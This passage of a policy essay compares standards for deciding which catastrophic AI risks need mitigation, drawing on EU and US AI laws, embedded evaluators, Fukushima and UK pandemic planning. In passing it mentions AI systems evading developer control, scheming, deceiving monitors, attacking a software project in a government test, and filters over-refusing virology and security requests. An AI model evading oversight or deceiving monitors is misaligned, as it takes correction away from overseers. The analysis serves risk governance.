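Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their models might create. They write their own scenarios and criteria for accepting each risk, then justify both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

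Because the Code lists four risk categories, companies no longer make the whole screening decision themselves. The list is probably why OpenAI's governance framework, which has the same four categories, includes manipulation again. But the Code does not determine how strictly OpenAI must treat manipulation, and OpenAI has set no detailed risk tiers for it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (OpenAI's summary of the definition mentions only deaths.) The model must also have done one of three things:

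- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law also excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere, which makes marginal risk part of the legal definition. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. But they choose their own thresholds, and they have a reason to set lax ones, because they comply by meeting whatever threshold they set and break the law if they miss it.

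New York's legislature originally went further. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The state could have argued in court that a company's own judgement of the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to model it on California's law and drop the prohibition. The new version, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers.

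Congress has not settled on a national rule. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The bill explicitly covers loss of control and "scheming" by AI systems. Representative Sam Liccardo said in April 2026 that he would not co-sponsor Representative Jay Obernolte's forthcoming AI bill, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

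In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

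The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own policy, under which the developer has to make a strong argument that a model is safe, ideally judged by third parties. The draft instead requires the government to prove that the model is dangerous, using evidence held mostly by the developer.

### The worst-case rule in US environmental law

American agencies and courts have argued about similar wording for almost 50 years. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. An agency that includes a disaster in the study only has to analyse it, because the act doesn't prohibit harmful projects.

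In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversaw the National Environmental Policy Act, issued a rule for projects where important information was missing and too difficult or expensive to obtain. To go ahead with such a project, an agency had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was. In 1983 a court applied the rule to a planned oil port at Galveston, Texas, and required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay.

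The council dropped the rule in 1986, mainly because a worst case can always be made worse. If an agency analyses the loss of a whole cargo, a critic can ask what would happen if the spill coincided with a hurricane, and then with spawning season. The council concluded that the method led to "endless hypothesis and speculation" and distracted agencies from harms that were more likely and mattered more to the decision.

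Under the new rule, agencies still had to consider low-probability catastrophes, but only if "credible scientific evidence" supported the analysis and it was not "based on pure conjecture". The Supreme Court upheld the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State. State officials feared that development could reduce a herd of more than 30,000 deer by over half, and a lower court had ordered the Forest Service to do a worst-case analysis if it could not determine the effects. The justices held unanimously that the act did not require such an analysis and that the council had good reason to replace its rule.

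A requirement for credible evidence can discourage research, since an agency that does none will find no evidence of danger. The 1986 rule reduced this problem by requiring agencies to obtain missing facts that were essential to the decision, unless the cost was exorbitant. If they could not obtain those facts, they had to state what was missing and summarise the existing evidence. OpenAI has similarly promised to research dangers it cannot yet measure, but only those on its second list, which it chose itself.

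Disputes about which disasters to consider continued after the new wording. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not refuse to consider a terrorist attack on the Diablo Canyon plant in California just because it could not calculate the probability. In 2009 another appeals court let the commission leave terrorism out of its review of a New Jersey plant, partly because the attackers, not the plant's licence, would be the direct cause of the harm. An AI developer could similarly argue that if a novice used its model to release a virus, the novice would be the direct cause of the harm.

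The council rescinded all its regulations in 2025, after a court questioned its power to issue binding rules and President Trump told it to propose withdrawing them. Agencies now write their own procedures. Since 2023 the act has required them to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but no government-wide rule now specifies that these can include unlikely catastrophes.

### What each phrase would admit

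The table applies these standards to three scenarios. The environmental rules never covered AI, so their two rows show only how the wording would apply to these scenarios.

| Standard | A novice makes a virus | A model with a hidden aim takes over | Chatbots swing an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: four named risks and any others found | yes | yes | yes |
| California: "foreseeable and material" | yes | probably | no |
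| New York's first version: "unreasonable risk" | yes | if the risk is large enough | no |
| 1978 rule: worst case | yes | yes | yes |
| 1986 rule: "credible scientific evidence" | yes | in part | perhaps |
| Leaked draft: imminent catastrophic risk | rarely | hardly ever | probably not |

The virus scenario meets most of the standards, because people can point to laboratory trials and past epidemics. It doesn't meet the standard in the leaked draft, because of the word "imminent". A model that doubles novices' chances of success makes an attack more likely over several years, but the government might never be able to show that one was about to happen. A cyberattack could meet the draft's standard more easily, since evaluators can demonstrate a working attack within days.

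California's list includes models that evade human control, so a takeover could qualify. A developer might argue that a takeover is not foreseeable, because nobody has found a lasting hidden aim in a model. That argument has been weaker for smaller losses of control since July 2026, when a model attacked a real software project during a British government test. Similarly, the 1986 wording would require an agency to analyse deception and the evasion of monitors, for which there is evidence, but might allow it to set aside the final seizure of power as conjecture.

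California excludes the election scenario because of the kind of harm, not its probability. A rigged election need not injure anyone or destroy property, and manipulation is not on the state's list of harms. For this scenario, which harms legislators chose to list matters more than the exact meaning of "foreseeable".

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to get brief access to a model before its release and publish what the company allowed. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

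In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By 15 October six METR employees had begun work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions because it cannot publish safety-relevant information that would help attackers or competitors.

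METR may publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

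OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo also negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

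OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also says the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge, though he praises the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

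*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. It also has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for an authority that can give banks orders.

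Gyges is right about authority, since none of these evaluators can stop a release. But they can make it harder for a company to publish a more reassuring account than the one it believes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed "plausible". The public learned of this because METR had read both versions and was free to discuss the difference.

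Evaluators can also tell readers whether redactions matter. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report* that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Apollo's right to describe its own limits should be similarly useful. But OpenAI's assessors are there to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not to search for dangers missing from the company's list.

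### Who should set the line?

Developers know their models best and can act fastest. OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra within days of the first worrying results, before any regulator could have gathered the evidence for an order. These advantages are a good reason to let developers write scenarios and raise alarms, but a weaker reason to let them decide when an alarm is over, because by then outsiders have had time to examine the evidence.

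Regulators can bind every company at once, so a careful developer need not fall behind less careful rivals. They also answer to elected governments. But they can be slow and have conflicts of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and Congress abolished it in 1974 partly for that reason.

Independent experts are better placed than executives to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, although the estimates of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed differed by a factor of 200. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a different task. A virologist may know more than other people about how an epidemic would start, but has no special authority to decide how much risk of one everyone else should accept.

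The best argument for involving the public is that everyone would bear the risk of a catastrophe, including people who never use AI. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared deaths from various activities with their benefits, and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. His method assumed that people had accepted any risk they lived with, though many may not have known about it or been able to avoid it.

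The risk from AI can be compared with the risk that nuclear plants impose on people living nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 goal limits a nearby resident's risk of dying in a reactor accident to 0.1% of their risk from other accidents, or about 5 in 10 million a year. If the superforecasters' median is right and AI has a 0.38% chance of killing everyone by 2100, each person's risk averages about 5 in 100,000 a year, or 100 times the nuclear goal. At the AI experts' 3%, it would be nearly 800 times the goal. People might reasonably accept more risk from AI than from a power station if they expect AI to cure diseases, but nobody has asked them whether they would.

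In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development. Independent experts were the most popular choice to run safety tests, with 72% in favour.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults the same year. Of these, 64% said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The majority's position is close to a "cannot rule out" standard, and much stricter than the standard in the leaked draft. However, neither result shows how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept, or how much they would give up to reduce it. People's views on superhuman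 AI in general are also weak evidence of whether a particular chatbot needs another filter.

Legislators could make the choices that depend on values: how much harm counts as a catastrophe, how much risk is acceptable and who has to prove what. Technical experts could estimate the probabilities, and developers could run the tests. California's legislators set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 people, but they let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable and who has to prove what.

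## What does each standard cost when it is wrong?

Any standard for deciding which scenarios require mitigation will sometimes be wrong. People may ignore a scenario that then happens, or spend resources guarding against one that never would have happened. A less obvious mistake is to prepare for the wrong version of a real threat, like a town that builds a wall along the river and is then flooded from the sea.

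Some of these mistakes are easier to notice than others. After a disaster, investigators look for a warning that somebody ignored, and they often find one. Unnecessary precautions are harder to identify, because when no disaster happens, it is hard to tell whether the precautions prevented one. People who prepare for the wrong version of a threat can look well prepared until the real one arrives, because they have plans and budgets to show.

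### The warning at Fukushima

In 1966 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ordered the first reactor for its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its engineers based the tsunami defences on the wave that followed the 1960 earthquake in Chile and designed for a water level of 3.122 metres, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. The main buildings of the four southern reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

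In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating how high a tsunami could get at a nuclear plant. The method started from past tsunamis and varied the details of the earthquakes that caused them. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* says that the company applied this method, calculated a height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, raised some pumps and made some buildings watertight.

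Five months later, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a more worrying assessment. Its experts counted three great tsunami earthquakes along the Japan Trench since 1600, none of them off Fukushima, but they saw no reason why the next one could not happen there. They treated the long strip beside the trench as a single zone and estimated about a 20% chance of such an earthquake somewhere in it within 30 years. The engineers' method had assumed that no earthquake of this kind would occur off Fukushima.

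In 2006 regulators told operators to recheck their plants against very rare but possible tsunamis. TEPCO had a subsidiary combine the official assessment with the engineers' method. In spring 2008 the subsidiary reported that a wave could reach 15.707 metres at the south-eastern edge of the site, leaving water 2 to 2.6 metres deep around the reactor 4 buildings.

That July Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question before the company built any new defences. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, accepted the decision in August. At a meeting in February 2009, the chairman and the president heard that a wave of about 14 metres was possible. The reactors kept running, and TEPCO did not report the calculation to the regulator until 7 March 2011.

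Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded almost the whole site, up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings. The water disabled the emergency power supply, which was on the ground floors and in the basements. Three reactors overheated, and hydrogen explosions tore buildings open. More than 22,600 people were still evacuees in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). TEPCO expects to pay 13.67 trillion yen (about $86 billion) in compensation, according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026).

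The 2002 assessment was uncertain, but TEPCO should have acted on it anyway, as a rough calculation shows. A 20% chance of an earthquake in 30 years is about one in 135 a year for the whole zone. If a quarter of those earthquakes were close enough to flood the plant, the chance of a flood was about one in 540 a year. Someone who thought the assessment had only a 10% chance of being right, and ignored every other source of tsunamis, would still have estimated a chance of one in 5,400 a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's goal for existing reactors was to keep severe core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. The comparison is loose because not every flood would have damaged a core, but doubts about the warning did not make the risk negligible.

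It was reasonable to ask for more research but a mistake to leave the plant unprotected in the meantime. With Astra, by contrast, OpenAI tightened security before it continued testing.

### How the courts judged it

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the warning was reliable enough to require action. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel twice voted for a trial. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, for negligence resulting in death and injury. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court upheld the verdicts in 2023. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final on 5 March 2025, after Katsumata had died.

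The Supreme Court of Japan, in *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025), accepted the lower courts' view that the executives had no information showing a "realistic possibility" of a wave above 10 metres. It gave several reasons:

- The 2002 assessment offered no positive evidence, of a kind that experts generally accepted, that a great tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere in the zone.
- The Headquarters had itself rated its confidence in this part of the assessment as rather low.
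- Nuclear regulators and local governments had not fully adopted the assessment either.

The High Court had added that the experts seemed to have drawn one large zone only because they could not rule out an earthquake in any part of it. AI developers have added safeguards because of the same kind of "cannot rule out" finding, but these judges thought it too weak to make anyone criminally responsible. Their point about regulators and local governments worries me more, because if each organisation may ignore a warning when the others have, they can all ignore a sound one.

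The judges were also considering a very costly precaution. The prosecution argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant down until its defences were ready, not that it could have finished a seawall in time. The courts held that a step as serious as a shutdown, by a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, required strong evidence of danger.

One of the Supreme Court judges, Koichi Kusano, agreed with the verdict but thought the prosecution might have chosen a better charge. In his view, TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 calculation to the government promptly, but it waited more than two years and ten months. With a prompt report, the government could have ordered new defences. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not have restarted until they met the order, so they might all have been off when the tsunami came. Reporting the result would itself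 have cost TEPCO almost nothing.

Shareholders had more success at first. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Muto, Takekuro, Katsumata and the former president, Masataka Shimizu, to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the judges found the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability". The judges called the request for further study a "failure to take action". They reasoned that a nuclear accident could ruin the country, so an operator had to prevent one even if it was unlikely. They also found that TEPCO could have made the main buildings watertight in about two years, and that this could have prevented the accident.

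The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the presiding judge thought TEPCO should have respected the assessment but had no clear legal duty to act on it, because the assessment was not a sufficient basis for rapid construction work. *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat (2025), adds that the court did not consider the predictions "pressing data". The shareholders' lawyer said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

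Part of the disagreement is about what the defendants stood to lose. The law professor Masahide Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, defends the acquittals and argues that the law can judge the same conduct differently depending on the penalty. His argument helps explain how a criminal court and a civil court could reach different conclusions, but it doesn't explain why two civil courts disagreed.

The precaution each court had in mind better explains why they differed. The District Court was thinking of watertight rooms. The High Court stressed that halting the plant would disrupt the electricity supply and raise prices, according to *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. A warning can be too weak to justify closing a power station but strong enough to justify making rooms watertight. By the break-even rule, even a one-in-5,400 yearly chance of losing 13.67 trillion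 yen would have justified spending about 2.5 billion yen a year on a measure that reliably prevented the accident.

The acquittals also do not show that TEPCO made a good decision, because a criminal court decides only whether particular people are guilty beyond reasonable doubt. Someone planning a plant's defences has to decide how to protect against a danger that is still uncertain.

### Defences against the wrong wave

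Even if TEPCO had acted on the warning, it might have built the wrong defences. Residents sued the Japanese government for not forcing the company to act, and in June 2022 three of four Supreme Court judges rejected their claim. The majority reasoned in *原状回復等請求事件* (2022) that TEPCO would have responded to a government order by building a seawall designed for the wave it had calculated in 2008. They did not decide whether the warning was reliable.

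That wave would have come over the south-eastern side of the site, but in 2011 water also came over the eastern side. The real earthquake released more than 20 times as much energy as the one in the assessment. The majority concluded that the wall would probably not have kept the water out, and that roughly the same accident could well have happened.

The fourth judge, Mamoru Miura, thought TEPCO should have built a wall and also made the rooms with the emergency power supply watertight, as some plants in Japan and abroad had already done to some extent. The estimated wave height had just risen to five times the height in the original design. In his view, this showed how unreliable such estimates were, so the company should have prepared for the new estimate to be wrong too. A majority judge, Hiroyuki Kanno, replied that before 2011 hardly any expert had argued for adding such measures to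 a seawall.

Miura's reasoning is better advice for planners, because a watertight generator room helps wherever the water comes from, while a wall helps only against waves up to a certain height from certain directions. Kanno's reply may still be legally fair, since it concerns what a court can demand in hindsight.

Lower courts have continued to follow the majority. In September 2026, a court in Osaka again found the state not liable, reasoning that stricter regulation would hardly have prevented the accident (Zhang, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*).

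### Britain plans for influenza

British planners prepared for the wrong pandemic. They used a *reasonable worst case*, which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. This standard is meant to keep planning proportionate.

The government publishes many of these scenarios in its National Risk Register. In the 2017 edition, an influenza pandemic could make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. A separate entry covered new infectious diseases, which could make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, but by the end of 2023 more than 230,000 people in Britain had died with it, a toll within the range the register gave for pandemic influenza.

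The choice of disease mattered because influenza and Covid-19 call for different measures. Influenza passes from one person to the next within two or three days, which leaves little time to trace contacts, but existing antiviral drugs can treat it. People with the original strain of Covid-19 usually took about five days to develop symptoms, so tracing had more chance of working, but the stockpiled influenza drugs did not work against it.

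The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* of July 2024 examined how well the country had prepared. NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospitals and other health services, summarised the findings. The first flaw it lists in risk assessment is "too much reliance" on the single scenario of pandemic influenza. Another is that planners had concentrated on coping with a disease's effects instead of stopping its spread.

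The blog post *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds* (plawiuk, 2024) quotes criticism that a coronavirus pandemic was "foreseeable" after outbreaks of the related diseases SARS and MERS, and that leaving it out of the risk assessments was "a fundamental error". Officials had never rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns, and the influenza plan dated from 2011.

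The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. A health service that prepares for five diseases can spend less on each, but many preparations, such as the capacity to run large numbers of tests, would be useful for several of them.

The National Risk Register had already begun to change by its 2023 edition, in which the main pandemic scenario is a respiratory disease that is caused by an unspecified pathogen and could kill up to 840,000 people. Planners no longer have to guess the virus, but the register still describes one reasonable worst case, which doesn't cover a disease that spreads by touch or through water. The UK government's response to the Inquiry included a review of national resilience and a single Cabinet committee.

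AI developers could make the same mistake. A filter designed to stop a novice from asking about viruses does not stop an unreleased model from attacking another company, as happened to Hugging Face. The usefulness of isolating a developer's computers more tightly depends less on having guessed the right scenario.

### What AI safeguards cost

Precautions against a danger that never arrives can do harm themselves. In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that did not come. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials stopped the programme after about ten weeks.

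Nobody yet knows whether AI developers have made this mistake with their biology safeguards, but some of the downsides are known. Anthropic has published figures for its "constitutional classifiers", AI filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. In January 2025, it tested the first version on 10,000 automatically generated attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

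| Cost of the filters | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing to run the model | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Ordinary requests refused because of the filters | 0.38% | 0.05% |

For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the cost of the extra computing would have fallen from $237 million to about $10 million. Refusals would have fallen from 3,800 to 500 per million ordinary requests. The savings came largely from checking in two stages. A test that uses the model's internal activity and needs very little computing screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go on to a filter that needs more.

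By the break-even rule, if all of a filter's costs, including computing, fall 24-fold, the filter is worth having at a probability about 24 times lower. A safeguard that looked excessive in 2025 could therefore be sensible in 2026 even with no new evidence about the danger.

The filters became cheaper because Anthropic built an expensive version first and learned from it. A developer that waited for cheaper safeguards would save money only if another developer did this work first. This limits one advantage that the Frontier Model Forum claims for if-then thresholds, which is that they avoid "premature investment in safeguards".

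An average refusal rate can also hide a large burden on a few people. Suppose one request in 1,000 is about virology, and filters refuse 0.05% of all requests. If every refused request is about virology, virologists lose half their answers and no one else is affected. Security researchers have a similar problem, because a request to find a flaw in order to fix it looks much like a request to find one in order to exploit it.

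Developers can reduce this loss by giving vetted researchers fuller access, as OpenAI did for cybersecurity when it released Astra. Vetting takes time, though, and probably favours people at well-known institutions over students and independent researchers. Counting refusals does not measure the loss, because one blocked question may delay a vaccine while a thousand others come from idle curiosity.

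The harm from delay is even harder to measure. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The company released Astra 27 days after first warning about it, but would have spent some of that time on ordinary testing anyway. Anthropic's pause on releases has only just begun, so nobody knows its effects yet.

### Do too many warnings do harm?

People may stop listening to someone who keeps warning of disasters that don't happen. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. When it released the model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Developers have since given away far more capable models, and people still cite GPT-2 as an example of exaggerated fear.

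The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and most are false. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornado deaths were between 12% and 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But in a 2019 survey in the south-eastern United States, researchers found that residents had a poor idea of how many local warnings had been false. They thought that fears of false alarms making the public complacent might be overblown.

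Little sign has emerged so far that the public has stopped listening to warnings about AI. Six years after GPT-2, most Americans in the Gallup survey still wanted safety rules, though this does not show whether they would believe a particular warning. Exaggeration can also discredit a sound argument, as happened when people treated the climate scenario RCP8.5 as a forecast.

Critics also argue that large AI companies benefit from frightening people, because strict rules would keep out smaller rivals. The argument has some merit, since a laboratory trial with 153 novices costs a small company as much as a large one. A strict "cannot rule out" rule could also prevent a developer from releasing a model for anyone to download, because the developer cannot filter what people ask it afterwards. A company that sells access to a chatbot could add a filter and keep selling.

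But the companies' lobbying does not fit the theory well. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made large developers take precautions against catastrophes. The governor vetoed it. The strictest duties in SB 53, the milder law that followed, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was mild too. Large companies seem to prefer light, uniform rules to heavy rules that only they could afford. Even if a company profits from a warning, the warning may still be true, which is a good reason to have outsiders check it.

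### Who pays for each kind of error

A biologist whose question is refused can complain the same day, and a company can calculate what a delayed release costs it. The people who would be harmed if a developer failed to guard against a catastrophe can't complain beforehand, because they don't know they will be harmed. A developer that adjusts its rules in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them, even if they struck the right balance to begin with.

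The table compares the main standards by the errors they tend to produce. In practice, organisations combine them. For example, TEPCO designed its defences for a prescribed worst case based on past tsunamis, while the official assessment it doubted included a probability.

| Standard | What it tends to miss | What it tends to over-include | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable pathway | harms whose steps nobody can describe yet | long chains of very unlikely steps | developers pay to study remote scenarios; the public suffers the surprises |
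| Measurable pathway | severe dangers that are secret, slow or hard to test | dangers that happen to have convenient tests | people exposed to the untested danger |
| "Cannot rule out" | dangers nobody thought to test for | abilities that easy or saturated tests cannot exclude | users whose harmless requests are refused, and developers whose releases are delayed |
| Probability cut-off | rare events with poor estimates, and large risks divided into small ones | dangers whose odds experts overestimate | the public if the estimate is too low; operators and their customers if it is too high |
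| Prescribed worst case | other versions of the threat, and smaller but likelier accidents | events too rare to justify the defences | operators and customers pay for the defences; those hit by another version go unprotected |
| Scenarios without probabilities | how urgent each scenario is | dramatic futures that readers mistake for forecasts | planners who must guess the odds, and taxpayers who fund the result |
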